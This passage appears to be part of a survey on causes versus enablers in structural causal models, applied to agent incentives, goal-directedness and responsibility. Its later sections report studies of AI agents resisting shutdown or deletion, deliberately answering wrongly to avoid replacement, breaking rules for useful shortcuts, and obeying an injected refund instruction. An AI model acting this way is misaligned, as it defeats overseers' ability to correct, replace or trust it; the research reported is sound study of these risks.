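Cao, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *A Semantics for Causing, Enabling, and Preventing Verbs Using Structural Causal Models*, come closest to separating a background condition, such as oxygen, from a cause within one set of equations. They define causing and enabling an agent to do something. Their models give each variable a time and specify which variables represent an agent's mental states and actions. Under their definition, an agent can bring about an outcome if some course of action open to her would lead to it and another would not.

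With the technicalities removed, the definitions are:

- X enabled the agent to bring about an outcome if X happened, she could bring the outcome about, and she could not have done so if X had been different.
- X caused the agent to bring about an outcome if both X and the outcome happened, and X worked entirely through her actions. That is, if X had been different, she would have acted differently and the outcome would have been different, but if she had still acted as she did, the outcome would have been the same.

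Suppose a power cut, P, leads Nora to strike a match:

- M := P
- F := M AND O

M is now Nora's action. We can check the power cut and the oxygen against both definitions.

| | Could Nora still have started a fire? | Would striking the match still have started one? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No power cut | yes | yes | the power cut caused her to start the fire |
| No oxygen | no | no | the oxygen enabled her to start the fire |

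The power cut didn't enable Nora to start the fire, since she could have struck a match with the lights on. The oxygen didn't cause her to start it, because not all of its effect on the fire came through what she did. We can reach both conclusions without leaving the oxygen out of the equation, giving the match a substitute or deciding what is normal.

I think this distinction is the best reply to the claim that structural equation models can't tell causes from enablers. But it separates the oxygen from the power cut, not from the strike, which has a different role in the definitions because it is Nora's action. It also depends on marking M as an action. Suppose instead that a machine strikes the match and Omar opens a valve that lets in the air. F := M AND O is still correct, but now O is the action, and the machine's strike enabled Omar to start the fire. The list of agents and actions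 is extra information, though a modeller can often supply it easily. If there is no agent, as when lightning ignites a forest, the definitions don't apply. Cao and colleagues accept this and restrict their theory to events with agents.

An experiment tested the definitions with seven short animations. A farmer stands in a hallway with an apple at one end and a banana at the other, and a wizard can add or remove a rock that blocks the way to the apple. Eighty people took part, and eight of them failed attention checks. The test sentences used nine verbs, including "caused", "allowed" and "prevented". Each participant judged whether sentences with four of these verbs described the animations accurately.

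Hardly anyone accepted the corresponding verbs when a definition was not satisfied, and people accepted them often but far from always when it was. The definitions therefore seem to give necessary conditions for the verbs rather than their full meanings. A significant share of participants accepted that the absence or removal of the rock enabled the farmer to reach the apple even when he preferred the banana and went to that instead. This sense of "enable" is broader than the idea of a background condition, since the oxygen enables Nora to start a fire even on days when she doesn't start one.

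### Forces and tendencies

Phillip Wolff's theory of force dynamics starts from physical interaction. As Beller and Gerstenberg describe it, the theory uses arrows to represent the forces associated with an agent and a patient (the thing acted on). When the agent causes an outcome, the patient tends away from it, but the two forces together point towards it. When the agent enables an outcome, the patient already tends towards it and the agent helps it get there. Khemlani and colleagues illustrate prevention with a tent that tends to collapse and a pole that holds it up.

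For the fire, the natural patient is the firewood. Cold wood in a room full of air tends to stay as it is, and the match overcomes this tendency, so the match causes the fire. We might say that wood already heated by a match tends to burn and that the oxygen helps it, so the oxygen is an enabler. These labels fit ordinary speech well, but we got them by describing the wood's tendency before the strike in one case and after it in the other. If we start with hot wood in an airless chamber, it tends not to burn, and letting in oxygen overcomes that tendency, so the oxygen is the cause.

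So we have to specify which state of the patient to start from, much as we have to specify which values are defaults in theories based on defaults. But a tendency has the advantage that we can often investigate it by leaving the patient alone and watching what happens. It is less clear what force the oxygen exerts on the wood, since it reacts with the wood rather than pushing it. Wolff also holds that "cause" and "enable" exclude each other, which fits poorly with Beller and Gerstenberg's ratings.

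### Time and production

McHugh (2023), in *Causation and Modality*, argues that a causal model must represent time, the relation of parts to wholes, and which situations the laws of nature permit. This framework can represent every structural causal model, and also some situations that no structural causal model can. It might therefore contain a difference between causing and enabling that the equations leave out.

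McHugh uses it to analyse "cause" and "because". "C caused E" is true if C is true and sufficient to produce E, but the negation of C is not sufficient to produce E. A cause must therefore make a difference, be sufficient and produce its effect. The definition has no separate clause for enablers, so the oxygen can count as a mere enabler only if it fails one of these conditions.

Oxygen makes a difference, because there would be no fire without it. Production also seems an unlikely reason to exclude it as a cause, since it combines with the fuel throughout the burning. That leaves sufficiency, where timing may matter, as in one of McHugh's examples. A bank lends only to people who have 2,000 in savings and at least three years of higher education, so its rule has the same form as the equation for the fire. The manager tells a customer who has the education that she was turned down because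 she has no savings. She replies that she spent her savings on college, so if she had kept them she would have lacked the education and still not got the loan. McHugh traces their disagreement to an ambiguity about when the imagined change happens. The manager imagines her having more money now, while she imagines a change before she paid for college.

The same question applies to the fire. Suppose the oxygen has been in the room since morning and someone strikes the match at noon. If we consider the moment of the strike and hold everything else fixed, the oxygen and the strike are each sufficient for a fire. If we consider the oxygen in the morning, it was not sufficient, because it was still open whether anyone would strike a match. The strike at noon was sufficient because the oxygen was already there. On this second reading, only the strike satisfies McHugh's definition.

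This definition comes close to the everyday distinction, and it also gives the right result when oxygen leaks into a chamber where a machine has been striking matches all morning. But it requires us to consider the oxygen at an earlier time than the strike, although the fire also needed oxygen at noon. It also requires that in the morning it was not yet settled whether someone would strike a match at noon. If the state of the world that morning, together with the laws of nature, already guaranteed the strike, then the oxygen's presence that morning was sufficient for the fire after all.

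## What does it limit when we analyse an agent's incentives?

To define what it is to enable someone to act, Cao and colleagues had to mark one variable in a model as that person's action. Researchers who study artificial agents mark both the agent's actions and what counts as success for the agent, in a graph called a causal influence diagram. Its variables are decisions, which the agent chooses; utilities, which are numbers that measure how well things turn out by the agent's standards; and chance variables, which are all the rest. A decision has no equation until the agent adopts a policy, a rule for choosing based on what it can observe. An optimal policy maximizes expected utility. An arrow into a decision means that the agent can observe the variable at the arrow's start before choosing, and the other arrows represent influence, as in the fire model.

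In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) use these diagrams to work out which variables an agent has reason to observe or influence.

### A robot and a power switch

Suppose a robot spends the night copying files onto a server, and a power failure before morning would destroy the copy. A cleaner sometimes comes in and turns off the power. The robot can prevent this by guarding the switch, but guarding slows down the copying. The variables are:

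- D is the robot's decision, either to work only or to work and guard the switch.
- C is 1 if the cleaner comes, which has a probability of 0.2.
- T is 1 if the robot finishes its task. This is certain if it only works, and has a probability of 0.95 if it also guards the switch.
- P is 1 if the power stays on. It is 0 only if the cleaner comes and the robot is not guarding the switch.
- U, the utility, is 1 if the robot finishes the task and the power stays on, so U := T AND P.

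The diagram has the paths D → T → U and D → P → U, and an arrow from C to P. The robot can't see whether the cleaner is coming, so no arrow leads into D. We also assume the cleaner doesn't affect whether the robot runs out of time.

The agent's expected utility is 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 if it only works and 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 if it guards the switch, so guarding is optimal.

### Four incentive concepts

Everitt and colleagues define four concepts for diagrams with a single decision. One is value of information, which a variable has if the agent could get a higher expected utility by observing it before deciding. If the robot could see whether the cleaner was coming, it would guard the switch only on nights when the cleaner was. Its expected utility would be 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.99, up from 0.95. The concept covers only variables that the decision doesn't affect, so it doesn't apply to T or P.

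A variable has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it, meaning that some intervention on the variable would change the decision. C currently has no response incentive, because the robot can't see the cleaner. If we install a camera, C gains one, because the best policy is then to guard exactly when the cleaner comes. The cleaner's timetable then has one too, even if the robot never sees it, because the timetable affects the decision through C.

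A variable has value of control if the agent could do better by choosing that variable's equation as well as its own decision. The robot would be certain of success if it set P := 1 and worked without guarding, or if it set T := 1 and guarded the switch. Control of P or T would therefore be worth 0.05. Control of C would be worth the same, since the robot would keep the cleaner away.

An instrumental control incentive is narrower, because the agent's decision must be able to affect the variable. To test a variable X, we keep the optimal decision but let X alone behave as if the agent had made some other decision d. X has the incentive if, under every optimal policy, some such d gives

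E[U with X as it would be under d] ≠ E[U]

For P, suppose the robot guards the switch but the power behaves as if the robot had only worked, which gives 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. For T, suppose the robot still guards the switch but the task goes as if the robot had only worked, which gives 1 × 1 = 1. Neither number equals 0.95, so T and P both have an instrumental control incentive. C doesn't, because nothing the robot does affects whether the cleaner comes. *Incentives from a causal perspective* gives a similar example, in which Mr Jones cares about his grass and would like to control the weather but can't.

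Each concept has a matching test on the graph alone:

| Concept | The graph allows it for X if |
|---|---|
| Value of information | given the decision and everything else the agent observes, X can still be informative about a utility that the decision affects |
| Response incentive | a directed path leads from X to the decision, once we remove arrows for observations the agent doesn't need |
| Value of control | a directed path leads from X to a utility, once we remove the same arrows |
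| Instrumental control incentive | a directed path leads from the decision to a utility through X, or ends at X if X is itself a utility |

### What a path can show

These tests show only that some set of equations that fits the graph produces an incentive, not whether the robot's own equations do. The table repeats the calculation with different probabilities that the cleaner comes.

| Chance that the cleaner comes | Optimal decision | Expected utility | If T behaved as under the other decision | If P behaved as under the other decision |
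|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | guard | 0.95 | 1 | 0.76 |
| 0.01 | work only | 0.99 | about 0.94 | 1 |
| 0 | work only | 1 | 0.95 | 1 |

In the last row, P has no instrumental control incentive because the power stays on whatever the robot does, yet the graph is the same in all three rows. The graph also doesn't show how strong an incentive is.

The absence of a path is more informative than its presence, since it rules out the incentive whatever the equations are. *MONA* (2025) relies on this to compare two ways of training a system. In ordinary reinforcement learning, where a system learns to collect as much reward as it can over time, each action comes with a control incentive on every later state and reward. MONA is a training method that scores each action by its immediate reward and an overseer's approval. Its diagram has paths from the action through the current state to these two current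 rewards, but none through later states, so there is no control incentive on later states or rewards. The proof holds only if the diagram contains every route by which the action affects the reward.

The numbers in the table don't identify the robot's task either. In the first row, the robot accepts a lower chance of finishing the task to protect the power, which could make the power look like its real goal. In the second row, which differs only in how often the cleaner comes, the robot leaves the power at some risk for the sake of the task.

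### Is the equal treatment a mistake?

Treating T and P alike is correct if we want to predict what the robot will do. The robot fails if either one is 0, so it has reason to protect both. The power stays on most nights, so Halpern and Hitchcock's normality ordering would put it in the background, as it does with the oxygen. An analyst who therefore ignored the robot's incentive to protect the power would wrongly expect the robot to leave the switch alone. Guarding is optimal whenever the chance that the cleaner comes is above 5 percent, even though an undisturbed night is normal.

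Some experimental evidence also favours equal treatment. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) measured how often language-model agents break a rule when doing so would help with a task. Violations were rare overall, but making the forbidden shortcut more useful, or indispensable, increased them more than raising the stakes of the task or adding a threat to the agent's existence. We would expect this if the agents respond to what the task requires, though Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent strategic planning against users.

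The equal treatment is too coarse to show what the robot is aiming at. Imagine a second robot whose owner wants the files copied and also wants the lights on all night to deter burglars. A power failure wouldn't harm this robot's copy. Its utility is still U := T AND P, and with the same probabilities, its diagram and all its incentives are the same as the first robot's. But keeping the power on is part of the second robot's job, whereas the first robot only needs the power in order to do its job. If someone gave the server a battery, the first robot would no longer have any reason to guard the switch, but the second still would.

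Two papers from 2026 suggest ways to draw the diagrams that would show this. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) treats a utility as a function of the other variables and leaves it out of the causal graph, because what an agent counts as success isn't a further effect in the world. In one of its examples, one agent tries to maximise the number of bicycles in the world and another tries to minimise it. If each agent had a utility variable, the two variables would be related by logic and not by any causal mechanism. To follow this advice with the first robot, we need a variable S for whether the copy survives, with the equation S := T AND P. The first robot's utility then depends only on S, while the second robot's utility depends directly on T and P.

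*A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) gives a related rule for influence diagrams, where value nodes represent what someone values. A variable gets a value node only if it contributes value beyond what its effects contribute. For the first robot, S would get a value node. T and P would not, though they would still matter as means.

A careful diagram can therefore separate an agent's end from its means, but it does not separate doing the work from having the power to do it. T and P are both means to S, and they enter the equation for S in the same way, as the match and the oxygen do in the equation for the fire.

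### When the modeller leaves a condition out

An enabler that is missing from the diagram poses a greater danger. Suppose the modeller takes the power for granted and writes U := T. In this model, only working gives an expected utility of 1 and guarding gives 0.95, so the model predicts that the robot will ignore the switch. An analyst who searched the diagram for worrying incentives would find none involving the power, because the diagram has no variable for it. But a robot that learned from experience in the real office would guard the switch.

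Leaving the oxygen out of the fire model led to no false predictions because striking a match doesn't affect whether the room has air. The robot's decision does affect the power, so leaving the power out leads to a false prediction. A modeller can safely leave out a condition that has nothing to do with the robot, the cleaner or the copying. Suppose, for example, that the copy also survives only if the building doesn't flood. If the probability of no flood is 0.9, the expected utilities of both options fall by a tenth, and guarding is still better.

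So the modeller has to know which conditions the agent could affect, which is hard when a capable agent may find options its designers never considered. The agent's behaviour may also depend on conditions the designers left out. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) proves that, for almost all influence diagrams that meet its assumptions, one can work out the causal graph over everything that influences the utility using only the agent's optimal decisions under a wide range of interventions. An agent that decided optimally under all of those interventions would have to adjust to changes in the power supply, whether or not anybody had drawn a variable for it.

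### Finding agents by experiment

So far the modeller has declared which variable is the decision and which is the utility. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose identifying these variables by experiment. On their definition, a system is an agent if it would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to fit a pipe may block the water perfectly, but it is not an agent because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

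The main example is a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9, and otherwise in the left-hand one. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. If it tries to go right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If the ice gets so bad that the mouse usually slips the wrong way, a mouse that has learned about the change will try to go left to end up on the right. The mouse is an agent because its policy depends on how its choice affects its position.

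To represent this, Kenton and colleagues add a mechanism variable for each ordinary variable, which stands for the equation or probabilities that govern the ordinary one, such as how slippery the ice is. They then intervene on the mechanisms, let the system adapt each time, and record which changes affect which policies.

We can use the same method to tell ends from means. We cut a variable off from its effects and check whether the agent still adapts to changes in that variable's mechanism. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop adjusting to the ice, so its position is only a means. Getting the cheese has no further effects in the model, and the mouse changes its policy if the cheese is usually on the other side, so getting the cheese is the end.

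Suppose we make the survival of the copying robot's copy independent of both the task and the power. The robot then has no reason to respond when we change how often the cleaner comes, so the power is only a means to the copy's survival. By the same test, finishing the task is also only a means.

But the result depends on which variables the modeller includes. If we drop S and the utility and keep only D, T, P and C, the power has no effects left to cut. The robot still adapts to how often the cleaner comes, guarding the switch if the cleaner comes 20 percent of the time but not if it is 1 percent. The test therefore classes the power as one of the robot's utilities, although it is only a condition for the task.

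Kenton and colleagues recognise this relativity. They illustrate it with a designer's blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer itself, and whether its readings are correct:

| Variables in the model | Blueprint | Thermometer | Correct reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | decision | chance variable | utility |
| Thermometer and reading | not included | decision | utility |
| Blueprint and thermometer | decision | utility | not included |

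They consider each of these descriptions reasonable in its own context. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that whether a system is an agent at all depends on a frame, which includes an arbitrary choice of causal variables. "Arbitrary" seems too strong for the thermometer, since each description answers a sensible question. The robot is a more worrying case, because an analyst with only the smaller model could not tell that the robot would stop guarding the switch if the server had a battery.

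Whether something counts as an agent also depends on where we draw the system's boundary. A thermostat will not adapt if someone rewires the heater to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known this would happen. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. They say the same about most systems trained by reinforcement learning, which stop adapting when training ends.

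### Incentives that earlier diagrams missed

Their method also exposed problems in published analyses, including one about systems that recommend content. Such a system might push users towards extreme opinions, because these make clicks easier to predict. Everitt and colleagues had suggested rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions. Their diagram had no path from the recommendation through the user's changed opinions to the utility, so they concluded that the system had no instrumental control incentive on those opinions.

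Kenton and colleagues point out that this depends on where the predictions come from. If engineers fit the model to past users' clicks, the way recommendations change people's opinions affects the predicted clicks, and therefore which recommendations earn the most reward. The system would adapt to how it changes people, although the original diagram contains no path for this. They conclude that the graph tests are reliable only if the mechanism of every non-decision variable is independent of other mechanisms.

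In a common design, an "actor" chooses actions on the advice of a "critic" that predicts rewards. If a modeller treats only the critic as an agent, the graph test finds no incentive to influence the reward, even though the system as a whole acts to influence it. A diagram with two agents is accurate, but the test doesn't apply to it. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, note that existing work on incentives covered only one agent making one decision. A coarser diagram that treats the actor and critic as a single agent reveals the incentive, so adding detail doesn't always make an analysis safer.

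In an online comment on the work, Everitt said that its main value is in clarifying concepts such as influence and incentive, and that whether practical algorithms exist is "almost irrelevant". Other researchers have since run similar but simpler experiments on language models.

### Tests on language-model agents

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, gave an agent built on the model GPT-OSS-20B a grid to cross, one square at a time. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent needed a key and collected it in every run. When there was no door, the key was useless, but the agent still collected it in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its wrong moves were towards the key. The agent was therefore drawn to the key mostly, but not entirely, because it was useful. It may have picked up a habit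 of treating keys as important, which is neither an aim nor a sensible response to the grid.

Tests like this also have to allow for ability, since an agent may leave a key behind because it plans badly. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore scores an agent from 0, for random performance, to 1, for the performance it could reach by fully using its capabilities. Poor ability was hardly a problem in the two grids above, where the agent reached its destination in at least 98 percent of runs.

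Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, raise the more basic difficulty of distinguishing a system with a certain goal from one with the same goal plus another condition. For our robot, "the copy survives" and "the copy survives and the power stays on" are true on exactly the same nights. MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how well we can predict a system's decisions by assuming it optimises a given utility. On ordinary nights, their measure must give both goals the same score.

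Giving the server a battery would separate these two goals. Rajcic and Søgaard nevertheless conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. This seems too pessimistic about particular conditions, because an experimenter can test any one extra condition by breaking its link with the goal. But there will always be more conditions that nobody has thought to test.

The question matters in practice when the enabler is the agent itself. An agent usually can't finish a task after someone shuts it down, so its continued operation lies on a path to almost any utility. An agent that resists shutdown may therefore be protecting the task or itself. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models in 142 scenarios where a simulated user asks an agent to make a decision about itself, such as accepting deletion or handing over its work. The agents resisted, stalled or evaded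 the change in 26 percent of episodes. Zhang and colleagues call all such behaviour self-preservation, whatever the reason.

They then compared scenarios that differed only in who would bear the cost. Some of the results suggest that agents protect themselves as a means:

- When a user asked a coding agent to uninstall itself and delete its memory, it showed self-preservation in 10 percent of episodes. This rose to 54 percent when the memory also held a free clinic's only copy of its notes.
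- Agents resisted a cost cut at least as often when it would remove an ordinary tool (64 percent) as when it would remove the agent (51 percent).

Other results don't fit this explanation so well. Agents deliberately gave wrong answers on a short knowledge test in 24 percent of episodes when a high score would get them replaced and deleted, compared with 5 percent when it would not.

Lowering the stakes for the agent from permanent deletion to a restricted mode cut the share of episodes in which self-preservation blocked what the user wanted, from 24 to 12 percent. This seems to conflict with Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' finding that usefulness matters more than threats. But the two groups measured different behaviour in different models, and Zhang and colleagues found that effects varied a good deal between models.

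*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two earlier studies of self-preservation and finds that neither can distinguish an instrumental motive from a simpler pattern that the scenario triggers. In one study, a harmful act was the only option that preserved the model's goal, so the models may just have been solving the problem they were given. The matched scenarios in *SurvAIval* are an improvement, but Zhang and colleagues say an agent's actual motives still can't be established from the reasons it gives.

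The reasons at least respond to different changes. When the stakes were lower, the share of episodes in which agents cited their own fate fell from 10 to 3 percent, while the share in which they cited the task stayed at 12 percent. When the work was less likely to fail without the agent, the share in which agents cited the task roughly halved, and the share in which they cited their own fate didn't change. An influence diagram would show the same incentive to stay in operation in both cases, but a developer who wanted to reduce it would need to know the agent's reason to choose between providing a backup for the task and a milder alternative to deletion.

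## What does it limit when we assign responsibility, intention or harm?

Suppose a company lets a software agent pay its suppliers. An operator gives the agent credentials for the company's bank account, and one day the agent sends a payment to a fraudster. The variables are:

- A is 1 if the agent orders the wrong payment and 0 if it doesn't.
- C is 1 if the operator has given the agent credentials and 0 otherwise. Without them, the bank would refuse the order.
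- L is 1 if the company loses the money, so L := A AND C.

This equation is the same as the one for the fire except for the variable names. Both the payment and the credentials are but-for causes of the loss, so both are causes under every version of the Halpern-Pearl definition.

If the company only wants to prevent a repeat, it can safely treat the agent and the credentials alike, since either fixing the agent or withdrawing the credentials would work. Equal treatment also gave the right prediction for the copying robot, which had reason to protect everything it needed. But after a loss, people want to know who is responsible, and most would not hold the operator as responsible as the agent. Experiments can't settle how responsible each is, because everyone may already agree about what would have happened without the credentials.

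### Dividing up the loss

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, make causation a matter of degree. A cause's degree of responsibility is

1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other changes we would have to make before the outcome depended on that cause alone. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other votes must change before any one vote is decisive, so each voter has degree 1/6. After a 6–5 win, each of the six has degree 1.

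The company's loss already depends on A and on C, so k is 0 for each and both score 1. The score measures how much backup a factor had. If two operators had each issued working credentials, each operator would score 1/2 and the agent would still score 1, which may be the ranking we wanted. The ranking would reverse if two agents had each ordered the payment under one operator's credentials, with each agent scoring 1/2 and the operator 1.

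Developers who debug AI agents face the same problem. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) models a run of a language-model agent as a structural causal model. To test a step, the method has the agent redo that decision and continue, then measures how often the run still fails. In one example, a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to issue a refund. The method identifies the agent's decision to comply as the cause, rather than the later call to the refund tool.

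Some failures need two bad steps. Each step looks fully responsible if we hold the other fixed, so the two effects add up to about 2. If we let the agent redo the other step as well, each looks irrelevant. Shah therefore also uses Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages each factor's contribution over every order of adding the factors. For the wrong payment, whichever of A and C we add last makes the difference, so each gets 1/2. This removes the double counting, but interchangeable factors always get equal Shapley values, so the method doesn't distinguish the payment from the credentials.

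A model with too few variables does worse. *CausalFlow* (2026) counts a step as responsible if replacing it, and rerunning the steps after it, turns failure into success. Sharma (2026), in *CausalLoss-Fin*, objects that methods like this and Shah's test only the agent's own steps. He simulated payment agents, using simple programs in place of language models, and planted the cause of each loss. In 365 episodes the cause was one or more faulty messages, such as a payment confirmation that never arrived. A method restricted to the agent's steps attributed all of these losses, totaling $114,383.40, to the agent, and correcting the steps it identified recovered none of the money. It could not identify the messages as the cause because its model had no variable for them.

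Sharma adds the messages and splits each loss into three parts. Let π be the program, π* the best program that uses no privileged information, w the world as it was, and w₀ the same world with every message repaired:

- infrastructure: L(π, w) − L(π, w₀)
- policy: L(π, w₀) − L(π*, w₀)
- remainder: L(π*, w₀)

The parts always add up to the loss, but their sizes depend on the order of the subtractions. Suppose a company loses $100 only if a message goes missing and the program fails to double-check, and that π* would have double-checked. If we repair the messages first, the infrastructure part is 100 − 0 = 100 and the policy part is 0. Improving the program first reverses these values. Sharma has a reason to blame the messages in his planted episodes, since he started from cases that the program handled correctly and then added the faults, but someone investigating a real loss has no such starting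 point.

### Beliefs and costs

Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, which depends on what a person believed before acting. It is the person's average degree of responsibility across the situations they considered possible, weighted by how likely they thought each one was. In Chockler and Halpern's example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. Only one has a live bullet, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with the live bullet has degree of responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have degree of blame 1/10.

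The operator's degree of blame for the loss is the probability it assigned to A = 1, say 0.01. The agent's degree of blame is the probability it assigned to C = 1, which is 1 if it knew its credentials worked. The calculation is the same as for Pearl's probability of sufficiency, except that each probability is the operator's or the agent's own degree of belief.

The figure of 1 assumes that the agent knew the payment was wrong. If it thought there was only a 5 percent chance that the account belonged to a fraudster, its degree of blame is 0.05. We can also use the beliefs someone ought to have had. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor who gives a drug to a patient with high blood pressure without knowing that it is dangerous for such patients. Given what the doctor believed, the degree of blame for the patient's death is 0, but a lawyer could argue that the doctor should have read the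 literature. Similarly, if the operator ignored reports that the agent often paid fake invoices, and should have put the risk at 30 percent, the operator is more to blame than the agent. Beliefs can distinguish the agent's blame from the operator's, but a court or some other judge must decide whose beliefs to use.

Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and alternative actions. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, include both. To find how blameworthy an action is, they compare it with each alternative:

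blameworthiness = (reduction in the chance of the bad outcome) × (N − extra cost of the alternative) / N

They then take the highest result. The cost matters because we don't usually blame Bob for Tom's death if Bob could have saved Tom only by dying himself. N is a number larger than the cost of any available action. The smaller N is, the more an alternative's cost reduces the blame for not choosing it.

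Suppose the operator could have withheld the credentials and had staff pay invoices by hand, at a cost of 20, while the agent could have confirmed the account number with the supplier, at a cost of 2.

| Alternative | Reduction in the chance of loss | Extra cost | Blameworthiness if N = 100 | Blameworthiness if N = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator withholds credentials | 0.01 | 20 | 0.008 | 0.002 |
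| Agent confirms the account | 0.05 | 2 | 0.049 | 0.046 |

The agent is about 6 times as blameworthy as the operator if N, which sets the weight given to cost, is 100, and 23 times if N is 25. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that this weight is "somewhat subjective". They also let the modeller choose the probabilities, since a drunk driver shouldn't escape blame just for thinking an accident was unlikely.

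This measure has trouble with cases where a backup would have caused the same outcome. In an example from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, Jones poisons Smith, but if he hadn't, Black would have persuaded him to shoot Smith instead. If Black was certain to succeed, Jones has blameworthiness 0, although he caused the death and intended it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find this reasonable, because in real life we can hardly ever be certain of such a backup. The measure has more trouble with groups. If every fisherman rightly expects the others to overfish, each one's blameworthiness for the collapse of the stock is low, though the fishermen could have prevented it as a group. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also defines degrees of responsibility for groups, which take into account what each agent was capable of.

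### Duties

Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, use duties to distinguish between causes. Their system keeps a signed record of the messages between AI agents, robots and human supervisors. After an accident, it calculates degrees of responsibility from the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, so the payment and the credentials would again both score 1. It then treats a party as culpable only if that party was a cause and also broke a duty that somebody had registered for it.

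Du and Chen have a good reason for requiring both. A malicious agent could follow the rule "if this colleague has sent a message, issue a harmful command and cite the message; otherwise behave". The harm would then depend on the colleague's message, so the message would score 1 even though it was innocent. They prove that no such scheme can make a party culpable if that party kept its duties.

Du and Chen tested the system on teams of language models that solved mathematics problems, with some faults added on purpose. Including duties cut the average error in assigning responsibility from 0.408 to 0.170, but the comparison favours the full system because they also used duties to define the correct answers. More informatively, changing only the standard of duty changed the finding on culpability in 69.8 percent of cases. For the wrong payment, whoever writes the list of duties decides who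 is culpable, because a duty to confirm new account numbers would make the agent culpable, while a duty to restrict credentials to known accounts would make the operator culpable.

### Does an agent intend what it needs?

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner test whether an agent intends to affect a variable by fixing that variable at the value the agent's action would give it. The agent intends to affect the variable if some alternative action is then at least as good for the agent, so the agent no longer has a reason to prefer the original action. If several variables must be fixed for this to hold, the agent intends to affect the smallest set that works.

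*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) refines this into a definition of intending a particular outcome in particular circumstances. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. By this definition, he intended to get the money, because he would not start the fire if he were sure to get the money anyway. He did not intend to destroy the car, because he would still want to start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

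An agent's means to its goal count as intended. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, run the espresso machine and avoid being switched off, because it could skip any of these steps if that step were sure to happen anyway. Conditions that were already in place do not count as intended. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if the outcome lies on a path from its decision to its utility. The same condition is the graph test for an instrumental control incentive. The payment agent did not intend to have the credentials, because they come before its decision. It would have intended to have them if it had asked for them in order to pay the invoice.

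This distinguishes a means from a background condition, but the modeller has to specify the agent's decision and utility. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's older definition of intending to bring about an outcome makes this distinction less reliably. Ward and colleagues describe a recommender system that does best when the user falls asleep with the app still running. The system can't influence whether the user falls asleep, yet the older definition implies that it intends this, while Ward and colleagues' definition does not.

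Neither definition helps with an honest mistake. The payment agent's goal was to pay a supplier, and the operator's was to get the invoices paid. Doing nothing would not have served either goal as well, even if the loss were going to happen anyway, so neither the agent nor the operator intended the loss.

The choice of variables also affects which outcomes count as intended. In a version of the trolley problem, someone diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where it hits a man and stops before it reaches five others. If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, the person counts as intending to hit him but not to kill him. If it has only a variable for his death, the person counts as intending to kill him. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think the smaller model is appropriate for someone who can't imagine hitting the man without killing him.

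We also choose which alternatives to compare with the action. In another example from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. If the alternative is not to work at all, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her, since staying at home would still be worse if it brought him only one of these benefits. If the alternative is another job that pays the same but would please his parents instead, he intends only to impress his girlfriend, because he would have earned the money anyway. When we choose the second comparison, we take the pay for granted, much as people do with the oxygen.

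We can't easily read an AI system's beliefs and utilities, so Ward and colleagues also offer a behavioural test for intention. They guarantee an outcome and see whether the system acts differently. When they asked OpenAI's GPT-4 whether to chew aspirin during a suspected heart attack, it told the user to call for help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was coming, it recommended the aspirin. By this test, GPT-4 had intended its first answer to get the user an ambulance.

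The test can also mislead when the added sentence changes more than the outcome it is meant to guarantee. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user claimed to already know how to make it. By the test, GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. More likely, the added sentence drew attention to what the text was about.

*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) applies the definition to the system's design, so an outcome is intentional if developers chose the algorithm's structure to bring it about. This may be easier to establish from documents than a model's own reasons, but it concerns the developers' intentions, not the model's.

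### Harm compared with what?

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) measures harm by how much better off a person would have been if the agent had taken a default action. Suppose a disease kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60 percent of patients and has no effect on the rest, while another cures 80 percent and kills the other 20 percent. In total, 80 percent survive under both treatments. If the default is no treatment, the first treatment harms nobody, but the second harms 10 percent of patients, because half of those it kills would have lived without it. An agent that gives extra weight to harm will therefore choose the first treatment, as doctors do.

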